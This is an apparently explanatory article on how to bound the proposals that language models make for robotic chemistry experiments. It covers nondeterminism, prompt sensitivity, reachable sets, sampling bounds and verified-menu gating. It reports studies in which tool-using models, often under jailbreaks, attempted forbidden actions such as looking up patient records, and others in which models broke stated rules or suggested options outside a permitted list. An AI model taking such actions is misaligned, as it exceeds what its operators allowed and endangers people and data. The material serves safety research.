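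The missing paper also affected the amounts. With it, the model correctly calculated that 0.25 mL of one light absorber's suspension contains about 0.017 mg of solid. Without it, the model aimed for around 2 to 10 mg, which is typical of bulk versions of these materials but more than a hundred times as much. The robot could not have delivered that, because even 5 mL of the most concentrated suspension holds less than 0.5 mg. The dilute stock solutions therefore limited the amount regardless of what the model proposed. A model that orders pure reagents from a stockroom would have no such limit, and a hundredfold increase in scale can turn a harmless reaction into a runaway one.

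Past results seem to narrow the proposals further, since the distance between restarts fell from 0.18 to 0.07 once the model had 23 batches to read. It isn't clear whether the model learned from the measured yields or mostly copied recipes that appeared many times in the record, and the new instruction may have contributed too. Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested the role of results directly in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by shuffling them, so that each past experiment carried another experiment's outcome. Shuffling had no impact on how well the open-source models they tested performed on problems in genetics and molecular design.

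That finding is consistent with the Liverpool one. Shuffling the results could change which experiments a model proposes without changing their average quality. The models also differ, and GPT-5.1 may make better use of data. But it would be unwise to assume that a model will avoid a dangerous mixture just because the record contains a bad result for it.

A model can also lose information that it had clearly taken in earlier. By batch 29 of one branch of the Liverpool campaign, the best recipe used 1.25 mL of platinum solution. The model's summary of that batch instead returned to a 0.5 mL recipe that had been best under an earlier, longer light exposure, and this affected every remaining batch in the branch. The team attributes the error to a failed data-analysis tool and the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Earlier in the campaign, another tool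 failure led the model to propose the same 16 recipes for two batches in a row. In a later branch, the analysis failed in four of ten batches and people had to restart it.

The team lost some experiments to these failures, which could have been dangerous if the missing information had been that a certain amount overheats. A limit that exists only in a model's input text can disappear when the text gets too long or a tool breaks, whereas an optimizer's constraint function applies throughout the campaign.

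### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token. The same prompt should then give the same text, but it often doesn't, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number BF16 can represent above 1.0 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0.

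A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the software may split the sums up differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service at the same moment can therefore change the last digits of a score. This affects the text only when the top two tokens almost tie. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The two answers differed from that word on.

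How often batching changes the model's top token depends on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. In a 16-bit format more precise than BF16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes.

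In BF16, the top token changed at 320 steps, about 1% of the total. If such changes were independent, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. In a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

The effect can also disappear at some text lengths. A little over half of the steps showed some rounding difference when the texts were 256 tokens long, but none did at 512 tokens. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable at every length.

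These differences can affect both the wording of an answer and whether it is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The spread was usually only 1 or 2 points on larger sets of problems and for models that answer more briefly. Long working gives near ties more chances to occur, so a model that reasons at length about an experiment is probably more exposed to these differences than one that answers immediately.

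Rounding also matters above temperature zero, where it shifts the probabilities the software draws from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in four models and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but much smaller for those near 0 or 1. Rounding should therefore do little by itself to make a rare dangerous option common. If it raised the score of a 1-in-1,000 option by 0.1, the option would still appear only about once in 900 draws. The larger risk comes from near ties earlier in the text. If rounding changes the solvent from toluene to DMSO, a base that was harmless in toluene may be explosive in DMSO.

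Engineers have several ways to reduce the problem:

| Fix | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size | About half the speed | The same output for every batch size |
| Use 32-bit numbers throughout | About twice the memory and computation | No changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
| Store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32 | Extra computation, but less memory than 32 bits throughout | Nearly repeatable output |
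| Recalculate only the steps with near ties | Rechecking 8% to 18.6% of steps | The same output for every batch size, in at least one tested model |
| Train the model to widen the gap between its top two scores | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy | 38.1% of answers still differ, down from 53.8% |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty developed the training method themselves and credit a version of the fixed-order method to the company Thinking Machines Lab. The third row describes LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues built. All five methods need control over the model or the server, which a laboratory that rents a model from a provider doesn't have. For a laboratory with that control, the main benefit is being able to replay a bad proposal exactly and trace its source.

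### Small changes of wording

Even with no randomness in its output, a model can give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing to a chemist. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several measurements of this effect. In one, changing only separators, capital letters and spacing moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so current models may well do better.

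In Sadrieh's own experiments on four more recent models, an average of 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between the phrasing and the question, so a phrasing that helps with one question may hurt with another. This helps explain why the problem is hard to fix by finding a good prompt. If the same holds for chemistry, a prompt that produced safe proposals for one reaction could do worse on the next, and testing it on a few reactions wouldn't show that it works for others.

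The most relevant evidence for safety comes from tests of what models do when they can act. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked them to take forbidden actions, such as looking up patient records. Many requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers varied the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's request. One version added nothing, one told the model to check that each action was authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action.

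| Model | Nothing added | Told to check | Encouraged to use tools | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

A few sentences in the prompt changed the rate of safe behaviour by 21 to 57 percentage points. Telling the model to check helped in every case, so a laboratory should do it. But even with the best combination, models attempted something forbidden in 5% of runs. Surprisingly, DeepSeek V3.2 also behaved more safely when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It made about half as many tool calls under that prompt, which gave it fewer chances to attempt something forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why it made fewer calls.

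These tests used requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and newer models have since replaced most of the six, so the figures don't predict how much a routine chemistry prompt would change the rate of dangerous proposals. They do show that a safety result applies only to the combination of model and system prompt that was tested. An engineer who adds a line such as "use every available tool" to speed up a campaign could invalidate earlier tests without changing any safety instructions.

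Cartagena and Teixeira also compared requests that named a tool with requests that described only the goal. Five of the six models showed no significant difference in forbidden attempts, although the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. GPT-5.2 showed an overall difference of 10 points, but the direction varied by field. Naming the tool increased forbidden attempts by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and computer infrastructure, and reduced them by 19 points in human resources. A small average effect can therefore come from large effects that cancel out, much like the interaction that Sadrieh measured.

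In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the content of the model's own reasoning likewise affected its choices much more than the exact wording did. Inserting a general rule that people or animals come before property raised the share of choices that followed this priority by 19 to 38 points in four models. Deleting similar rules that the models had written themselves lowered the share by 10 to 15 points, but rewording those rules without changing their meaning did not. But software also samples the reasoning, so a helpful rule may appear in one run and be missing from the next.

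### One model name, different behaviour

A laboratory could keep the same model, prompt, documents and temperature and still get different behaviour, because the output also depends on the inference engine, the software that uses the model's stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a response. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey by Pape and colleagues that ran the same weights with the same prompts, settings and hardware on different engines. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points, so the choice of engine can affect safety as well as accuracy.

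Some of these differences came from default settings that a user could correct, and others from the numerical shortcuts that make engines fast. Verma found that even within one engine, changing only the component that calculates attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens) altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

Ordinary settings can matter even more. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on the same kind of mathematics problems when the engine limited each answer to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off nearly every answer. A provider that lowered this limit for a model used in a laboratory could cut off the end of a recipe, where the model might have put an instruction to add a reagent slowly or keep the flask cold.

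Researchers often leave these details out. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 papers that used locally run language models. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. A chemist who reads that a certain model proposed no dangerous experiments may not be able to find out which system was tested.

The weights can also change when a developer trains a new version. It is hard to tell from a model's explanations how much this changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues compared early versions of Qwen3.5 models with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well. When they made a clear choice, the later versions chose the low-risk person or animal about as often as the early ones did. But among matched cases with that choice, the share in which the model appealed to a general principle rose from 44% to 83%. A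 reviewer who read only the explanations would have overestimated the change in behaviour. A new version could presumably also change its choices while giving familiar explanations.

Most of the engine and rounding experiments used models with downloadable weights, so the researchers could hold everything else fixed. A laboratory that rents a model through a provider can record a dated version name if one is offered, but it usually can't see the engine, the number format or the batch size. The provider could also substitute a cheaper version without saying so. Fu and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can detect such substitutions by comparing outputs over many queries, but only after the change.

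A laboratory that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid most of this variation by freezing the weights, inference engine, prompt and batch size. It can't freeze the record of past results, because the purpose of a campaign is to add to it. After each batch of experiments, the model therefore receives an input it hasn't been tested on, and tests on earlier inputs don't show what it might propose next.

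## Can anyone work out everything a language model might propose?

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, so a laboratory might want to work out in advance everything a model could propose and review that set as it would an optimizer's search space. For a single prompt, this set is called the model's support. For a stated range of prompts and settings, it is called the reachable set, and it contains every output the model can produce under at least one combination of them. Without some outside restriction, the support is nearly every possible text, and nobody has a practical way to describe the reachable set.

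### Every text has some probability

Language models use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token has a probability above zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this applies even to continuations no person would write. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, and an unrestricted model could produce any text up to the length limit.

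The Falcon models, for example, have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10²⁴¹ possible 50-token texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but they include every dangerous recipe that fits in 50 tokens. If the search space S is the set of all texts, the containment premise is true but the safety premise is false.

In practice, computers round extremely small probabilities to zero. With 32-bit numbers, this happens when a token scores around 100 points below the top one. But nobody chose these zeros for safety, and which tokens get them changes with the scores.

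### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation methods such as top-k and top-p sampling make the support much smaller, but what remains depends on the prompt.

In the earlier example with four bases, sodium hydride scored −1.0, and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 gave it a probability of zero. Suppose a new entry in the record of past results, such as a high yield with another strong base, raised that score and left the others unchanged. At a score of −0.1, sodium hydride would still be cut off. At 0, the other three bases would have a combined probability of only 94.9%, so the software would keep all four and propose sodium hydride about once in 20 draws. A tester who had seen only probabilities of zero would have no warning of this jump.

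*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes how this method keeps more tokens when the model is uncertain and fewer when it is confident. In a chemistry campaign, the model would presumably be least certain about unfamiliar reactions, so top-p sampling would exclude the fewest tokens where people know least about the hazards.

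Truncation is meant to remove unnatural text, and *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) justifies it by the quality problems that low-probability tokens cause. It does little to prevent proposals to use a hazardous mixture such as sodium hydride in DMSO, because chemists often write about it. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which proposes a truncation rule, also describes it as very difficult to work out which kinds of whole sequences such rules disallow.

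A model can also replace softmax with entmax, used in *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), which can give tokens a probability of exactly zero without a separate cut. Which tokens get zero still depends on their scores, which depend on the prompt. A laboratory that rents a model may not be able to set a cut. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting the user supplies.

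### A deterministic model can still have an unknown set

It is tempting to blame randomness for all this, but whether a proposer is random and whether anyone can describe its possible outputs are separate matters:

| | Known set of outputs | Unknown set of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | An optimizer that always runs the highest-scoring option on a fixed list | A language model writing free text at temperature zero, with rounding differences removed |
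| Random | A rule that picks at random from the toy example's 106 conditions | A language model writing free text at temperature 1 |

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic language model cannot have more different outputs than it has possible inputs. For a model that generates text randomly, the only limit is the number of possible texts. If the model is deterministic and there is only one prompt, the laboratory can therefore find out everything it might propose by running it once.

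A campaign can have billions of possible prompts. Suppose the first batch contains five fixed experiments, and the record in the prompt gives each yield as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. There are 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, possible records after that batch. A deterministic model would propose one second batch for each record, but a reviewer would have to run the model on all of the records to find every second batch it might propose. Each later batch multiplies the number of possible records again.

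Nobody knows what an ordinary optimizer would pick for each of the same 10.5 billion records either. This does no harm because the optimizer can only pick from a list. The language model has no such list, even with its randomness removed.

A theoretical result makes it unlikely that anyone will find a fully general way to work out a model's possible outputs from its weights, without running it on every prompt. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right prompt. No program could predict for every prompt whether that transformer will ever produce a certain output, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The proof shows only that one such transformer exists, and commercial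 models may be easier to analyse. Limits on the length of prompts and answers also make a laboratory's version of the problem finite, though it is still far too large to solve by trying everything.

### Listing the outputs for one prompt

Researchers have tried to explore a model's outputs systematically for a single prompt, with very short answers. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built a tree of the likely continuations of a few opening words. In one test, they continued "The player won because" by five tokens. At each step they kept the most likely tokens until these added up to 80% of the probability, or until they had kept 15, and treated the rest as unexplored.

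The tree for Mistral-7B had up to 260,351 nodes and took about 13.5 hours to build and check. Gemma-7B, which spread its probability over far fewer tokens, needed 94 nodes. Even the large tree could leave out most of the probability. If every step kept exactly 80% of it, five steps would keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use a more efficient search that keeps track of what it hasn't explored. It needs an automatic test that labels any complete answer acceptable or unacceptable. The search then works as follows:

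1. It starts with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
2. It takes the most probable answer that it hasn't yet dealt with. If that answer is unfinished, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and each one creates a new, longer answer. If it is complete, the test labels it.
3. It repeats step 2 until every remaining answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until it runs out of time.

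If the search finds acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a total of 5%, the true probability of an acceptable answer must be between 70% and 95%. These limits are certain for that prompt, assuming the test is right, because they allow for the unexplored 25% being entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five open models, with answers of up to 16 or 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes on the longer tasks. When they checked Qwen3-4B for toxic text, the lower and upper limits averaged 68% and 91%, so more than a fifth of the probability remained unexplored. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. On a test for insecure computer code, they classed 54 prompts as safe and 103 as risky for the same model, but couldn't classify the other 143.

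A rule that tolerates one bad answer in ten would be useless for preventing explosions, and the unexplored part contains the improbable answers that a laboratory would worry about. A lower tolerance shrinks that part but makes the search take longer, and the search also grows rapidly with the length of the answer. A full recipe with amounts and instructions can easily exceed 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues could process 300 prompts in just under 25 minutes by running many searches at once. At that rate, processing the 10.5 billion possible records after one small batch would take more than a thousand years.

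### Reachable sets

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, such as how an autopilot keeps an aircraft on course. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. They start with a fixed piece of text x₀ and let somebody add up to k tokens u in front of it. The reachable set is

R(x₀, k) = {y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model produce y after x₀}.

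They used temperature zero to keep the analysis simple, so each u gives one output. They then took passages from Wikipedia and searched for added tokens that would make a chosen token come next.

They could make the model produce the word that actually came next in over 97% of cases by adding ten or fewer tokens. They also chose target tokens evenly across the model's ranking from most to least likely, and could get Falcon-7B to produce 46% of them. Among these reachable targets, unlikely tokens needed hardly more added tokens than likely ones. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

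These models are old and small, and a search algorithm chose the added tokens, so a chemist would rarely type anything like them. But the results show that an output's low probability under one prompt is poor evidence that the model can't produce it under another. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a behaviour has any probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it.

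The searches can show that an output is reachable, but a safety argument needs to show that certain outputs are unreachable, and a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work. Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable with k added tokens, but their proof doesn't cover a full model, which combines many such layers with other components. The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) still describes measuring reachability as challenging, because the set of possible texts is so large and has no obvious structure.

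### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

GenCtrl, developed mainly at Apple, sorts outputs into categories instead of trying to determine the exact outputs. The user chooses the starting text, a probability distribution over prompts and a measurement that assigns every output to one of N categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or 100 classes of chemical mixture. The method draws a prompt at random, runs the model, records the category and repeats this m times. The recorded categories are its estimate of the reachable set.

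Cheng and colleagues prove how many samples are enough. If

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the samples include every category whose probability is p or more. Here m is the number of independent samples and N is the number of categories. The user chooses p, the rarest category that the estimate has to catch, and δ, the acceptable chance of missing one or more categories at least that common.

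The proof starts with a single category of probability p or more. One sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such categories, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the second term in the formula. The first term is there because seeing N categories takes at least N samples.

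With N = 100, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the second term is log(0.0005) / log(0.99) = 756.3, so the user needs 757 samples. Other choices, all with δ = 0.05, give:

| Rarest category to catch (p) | Samples for N = 2 | Samples for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 72 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 368 | 757 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 | 7,598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 | 76,006 |

The number of samples needed only about doubles when there are fifty times as many categories, but it grows about a hundredfold when the categories to be caught are a hundred times rarer. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works, so it can be used with a rented model. It is also not very wasteful. In a check with Gemma3-4B, the formula required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough.

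### What GenCtrl found on real models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether users can get the outputs they ask for, using simple requests to three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. One request was to write text with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1, with up to five attempts and feedback after each. They call an output controllable if it can be reached from at least 90% of starting texts.

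Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on another. When asked for a sentence with a certain average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B only 7%. But Qwen3-4B could reliably produce either an even or an odd number on request, and Gemma3-4B could not. Sampling at random instead of always taking the top token made the outputs more scattered but didn't change the overall pattern.

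Larger versions of Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, covered more of the formality scale. This helps a user who wants a particular style, but it also makes the reachable set larger. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random, so a model that can reach an output won't necessarily produce it when asked.

None of these tasks involved chemistry, and much stronger models are now available. A laboratory can't assume that a reachable set measured for one task or model will hold for another.

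### Where dangerous proposals escape the theorem

If the estimate omits an output that appears once in 10,000 tries, a user who wants formal text loses little, but a laboratory that wants to exclude explosions could lose a great deal. The theorem does not cover categories rarer than p, and dangerous proposals are likely to be among them. If a model proposed an obvious explosive once in every 20 tries, someone would notice and fix the problem before the campaign, so the dangers that remain after testing are mostly rare.

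Even if 36,887 sampled proposals were all safe, the true rate of unsafe proposals could still be one in just over 10,000. At that rate, a campaign as long as Liverpool's, with 912 experiments, would have almost a 9% chance of including at least one unsafe proposal.

The campaign's prompts also have to come from the distribution the user sampled. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution. In the Liverpool restarts, the recipe family that later did best made up less than 1% of the recipes before there were any results but most of them after 23 batches, so an initial test with p = 0.01 might well have missed it.

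A laboratory could repeat the sampling after every batch, using the real record. This is a sensible precaution because running a model 757 times is often cheaper than running a plate of reactions. But it no longer gives a guarantee for the whole campaign in advance, and the sampling could still miss rare categories.

Somebody has to fix the categories beforehand and assign each output to the right one. If a list of 100 hazard classes omits the explosive formed by sodium azide and dichloromethane, that mixture would be classed as something harmless. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two categories, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of samples manageable. But this assumes a measurement that can detect every unsafe proposal, and developing one is most of the original problem.

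Very fine categories avoid that judgement at the sampling stage but require many more samples. Suppose each of the 180,000 combinations in the Mitsunobu search space were a category, and the model proposed them all equally often. By the formula, seeing every one with 95% confidence would take up to 2.7 million samples, about 15 per combination. Writing out the list would be far easier, and a chemist would still have to review it.

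When nobody knows the categories in advance, an older statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can estimate the chance that the next output will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of samples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. If 1,000 proposals included 30 recipe families that appeared only once each, the chance that the next proposal belongs to a new family would be about 3%. The estimate applies only to further samples from the same source, and it doesn't show whether the new family would be dangerous.

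## Can the model be held to a menu that has been checked in advance?

A laboratory can put a gate between the language model and the robot. The gate is an ordinary program that looks up each proposal in the verified set S and discards any it doesn't find. The robot then runs only experiments that reviewers have already approved, so nobody has to know everything the model could write.

The robot never receives an experiment outside S, however likely the model is to propose it, so the model and the gate together satisfy the containment premise. If the hazard review was right, the set-based guarantee again holds in full for any prompt, temperature or model version.

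The gate has to be the only route to the robot, so a model that can run code must not be able to send commands directly to the instruments. The gate also has to check whole experiments. The toy example has four bases, five solvents and six temperatures. A gate that checked each against a separate list would allow all 120 conditions, including the 14 that reviewers removed, and would let sodium hydride in DMSO through.

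Developers can have the model pick a numbered option from a list, block forbidden words as it writes, or check what it has written. All three methods can enforce the same verified set of experiments, but they differ in how large a set they can handle and which experiments from it the model ends up proposing.

### Picking a number from a list

If S is short enough to fit in the prompt, the model can read the list and reply with the number of one entry. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) tested this on completed datasets of 81 to 921 materials. At each step, the model saw the past results and a randomly ordered list of the remaining materials, and chose one. The table shows the average number of choices needed to find the best material, for two of the five models tested.

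| Property to maximize | Materials | Random choice | Bayesian optimization | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magneto-optical effect) | 921 | 462 | 8 | 31 | 111 |
| Coercivity (resistance to demagnetization) | 921 | 448 | 92 | 210 | 236 |
| Strength of steels | 312 | 159 | 43 | 44 | 88 |
| Electrostrain (stretching in an electric field) | 81 | 40 | 18 | 14 | 14 |

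Every model did better than random choice on every task, but Bayesian optimization did best on three of the four. The order of the list also affected the choices. On the steels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly chose materials near the top and almost never went past position 100. When it compared materials in groups of 20 and then compared the winners, its average fell from 88 choices to 33. The same method raised Gemma 4 31B's average from 44 to 78.

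The choices still depend on the model and on how people present the options, as they do with free text. But every valid number refers to a material on the list, and software can discard any other number. A bias like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's preference for the top of the list can waste experiments without making any of them unsafe.

Long lists are harder to handle this way. With groups of 20, choosing one of the 180,000 Mitsunobu conditions would take almost 9,500 calls to the model. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, avoid this by having the model write a short program that scores every untested condition, so that ordinary code does the ranking. In each round:

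1. A set of conventional ranking methods, with no language model involved, picks a default condition.
2. The language model keeps, revises or replaces its scoring program in light of the results so far. If the new program fails a validity check, the system returns to an earlier one or simply runs the default.
3. The program's top-scoring condition becomes the alternative, sometimes after an adjustment that favours either conditions the conventional methods also rank highly or unexplored parts of the list.
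4. A fixed rule compares the default with the alternative and runs one of them.

Liu and colleagues replayed eight reaction-optimization tasks 30 times each, with five starting experiments and ten choices. On average, CARE ended closer to the best available condition than any other method tested. In further tests on three of the tasks, always running the program's top-ranked experiment did worse than the full system.

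A faulty scoring program can rank a poor condition first, but it can't add a condition to the list as long as the laboratory runs it in isolation. Without isolation, model-written code could alter the list.

### Blocking words as the model writes

Constrained decoding applies the restriction while the model is generating text. For the toy example, it could work as follows:

1. The software arranges the 106 permitted conditions as a tree, in which each branch is a token that could come next.
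2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software changes the score of every token that isn't on a branch to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) = 0, these tokens get a probability of exactly zero, and the remaining ones are scaled up to total 100%.
4. The software draws a token, moves along that branch and returns to step 2, until the condition is complete.

Once the text contains "sodium hydride", for example, the tokens that would lead to "DMSO" are blocked. This is called masking. Unlike top-p sampling, masking lets people decide in advance what to exclude, and no prompt can restore those options. The model can still reason in free text beforehand, as long as the mask covers the part that goes to the robot.

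*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every finished output is permitted, because at each step the text so far can still be completed as a permitted output. The proof doesn't cover outputs cut off by a length limit, which the laboratory has to discard. Masking limits what the model can write, whatever probabilities the model assigns, but it doesn't make the output sensible, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars*.

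Better models may still need this control. Zhang and colleagues studied models that write code in little-used programming languages, where a common mistake is to use a name that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept writing "T.Buffer", a name from a closely related language, instead of the correct "T.Tensor". Its proficiency in the related language led to the mistake. A model that is good at chemistry might likewise name the reagent that most papers use when the menu offers only a substitute.

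Zhang and colleagues' software keeps a list of the names that are valid at each point in the program and masks everything else. It eliminated invented names in models with 0.6 billion to 236 billion parameters and slowed generation by about 17% on average.

### Masking changes the odds

Masking restricts the model to permitted outputs, but it also distorts their probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rules permit 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Without masking, the model is equally likely to write any of these 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But masking allows either digit at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time and can then only write 00000, which gives that string a probability of 1/2.

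The same thing can happen near a hazard. Suppose a menu also contains dimethylformamide (DMF), a solvent similar to DMSO that can also explode with sodium hydride. Suppose too that the reviewers have banned the DMSO mixture but forgotten the DMF one. The model chooses sodium hydride as the base 10% of the time. It then assigns probabilities of 60% to DMSO, 30% to DMF and 10% to all other solvents combined. The table shows what each method would do with these invented numbers.

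| Proposal | No restriction | Masking | Discarding the whole proposal and drawing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydride with DMSO (banned) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Sodium hydride with DMF (missed) | 3% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Sodium hydride with another solvent | 1% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Any other base | 90% | 90% | 95.7% |

Masking makes the missed hazard two and a half times as common. By the time the mask blocks DMSO, the model has already chosen sodium hydride, and its next most likely solvent is DMF. Discarding the whole proposal lets the model start again with a different base. The choice between masking and discarding affects only how well the campaign performs, unless the review missed a hazard, in which case it also affects how soon the campaign encounters that hazard. Missed hazards are probably most common close to known ones.

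An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unrestricted model would then finish with a permitted output. With only 106 conditions, a laboratory that can see the model's probabilities could instead calculate the probability of each condition and draw from those. Larger sets need an approximation. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unrestricted outputs to estimate the correction. In tests on database queries and logical formulas, this brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the correct ones, by a standard measure, and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. The correction can only change the odds among tokens that the mask permits, so a bad estimate can't let a banned mixture through.

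### Checking the finished record

A laboratory that rents a model may not be able to change its token scores, but it can always check a finished proposal. This is easiest if the model writes a structured record, with separate fields for the base, the solvent and so on. Software then checks whether the record is in S and, if not, has the model generate another. If a fraction q of the model's proposals are in S, this takes 1/q attempts on average, which is barely more than one in the DMF example but 100 if only 1% of proposals qualify.

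*LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) uses such a filter in a computer search for new molecules. At each step, a language model suggests up to ten reactions from a library of 115 types. The software keeps only those whose added ingredients exactly match an entry in the catalogue of Enamine, a chemical supplier. It compares standardized codes for the molecular structures, so it doesn't matter that one chemical can have several names. Requiring an exact match is also cautious, because the software rejects anything it fails to recognize. But the catalogue lists what chemists can buy, and they can buy ingredients that are dangerous together, such as sodium hydride and DMSO, which can explode when mixed.

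Giving a model a form that lists the permitted options may not be enough to keep it to them. MacKnight and colleagues used function calling, in which a developer describes a form to the model, including the permitted values for each field, and the model fills it in. They wanted this to keep the models to the listed options, but report that "this does not always hold". When a model suggested a combination that wasn't in the dataset, they recorded no result and counted the attempt against the model's budget of experiments. In a laboratory that didn't check the completed form, the suggestion would have gone to the robot.

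The prompt also gave the models a simpler rule, never to repeat an experiment, but several broke it often enough to hurt their results. The Bayesian optimizer never repeated an experiment, because its software removes each tested condition from the list. MacKnight and colleagues recommend adding an explicit check for duplicates, which would also prevent a language model from repeating experiments.

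### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

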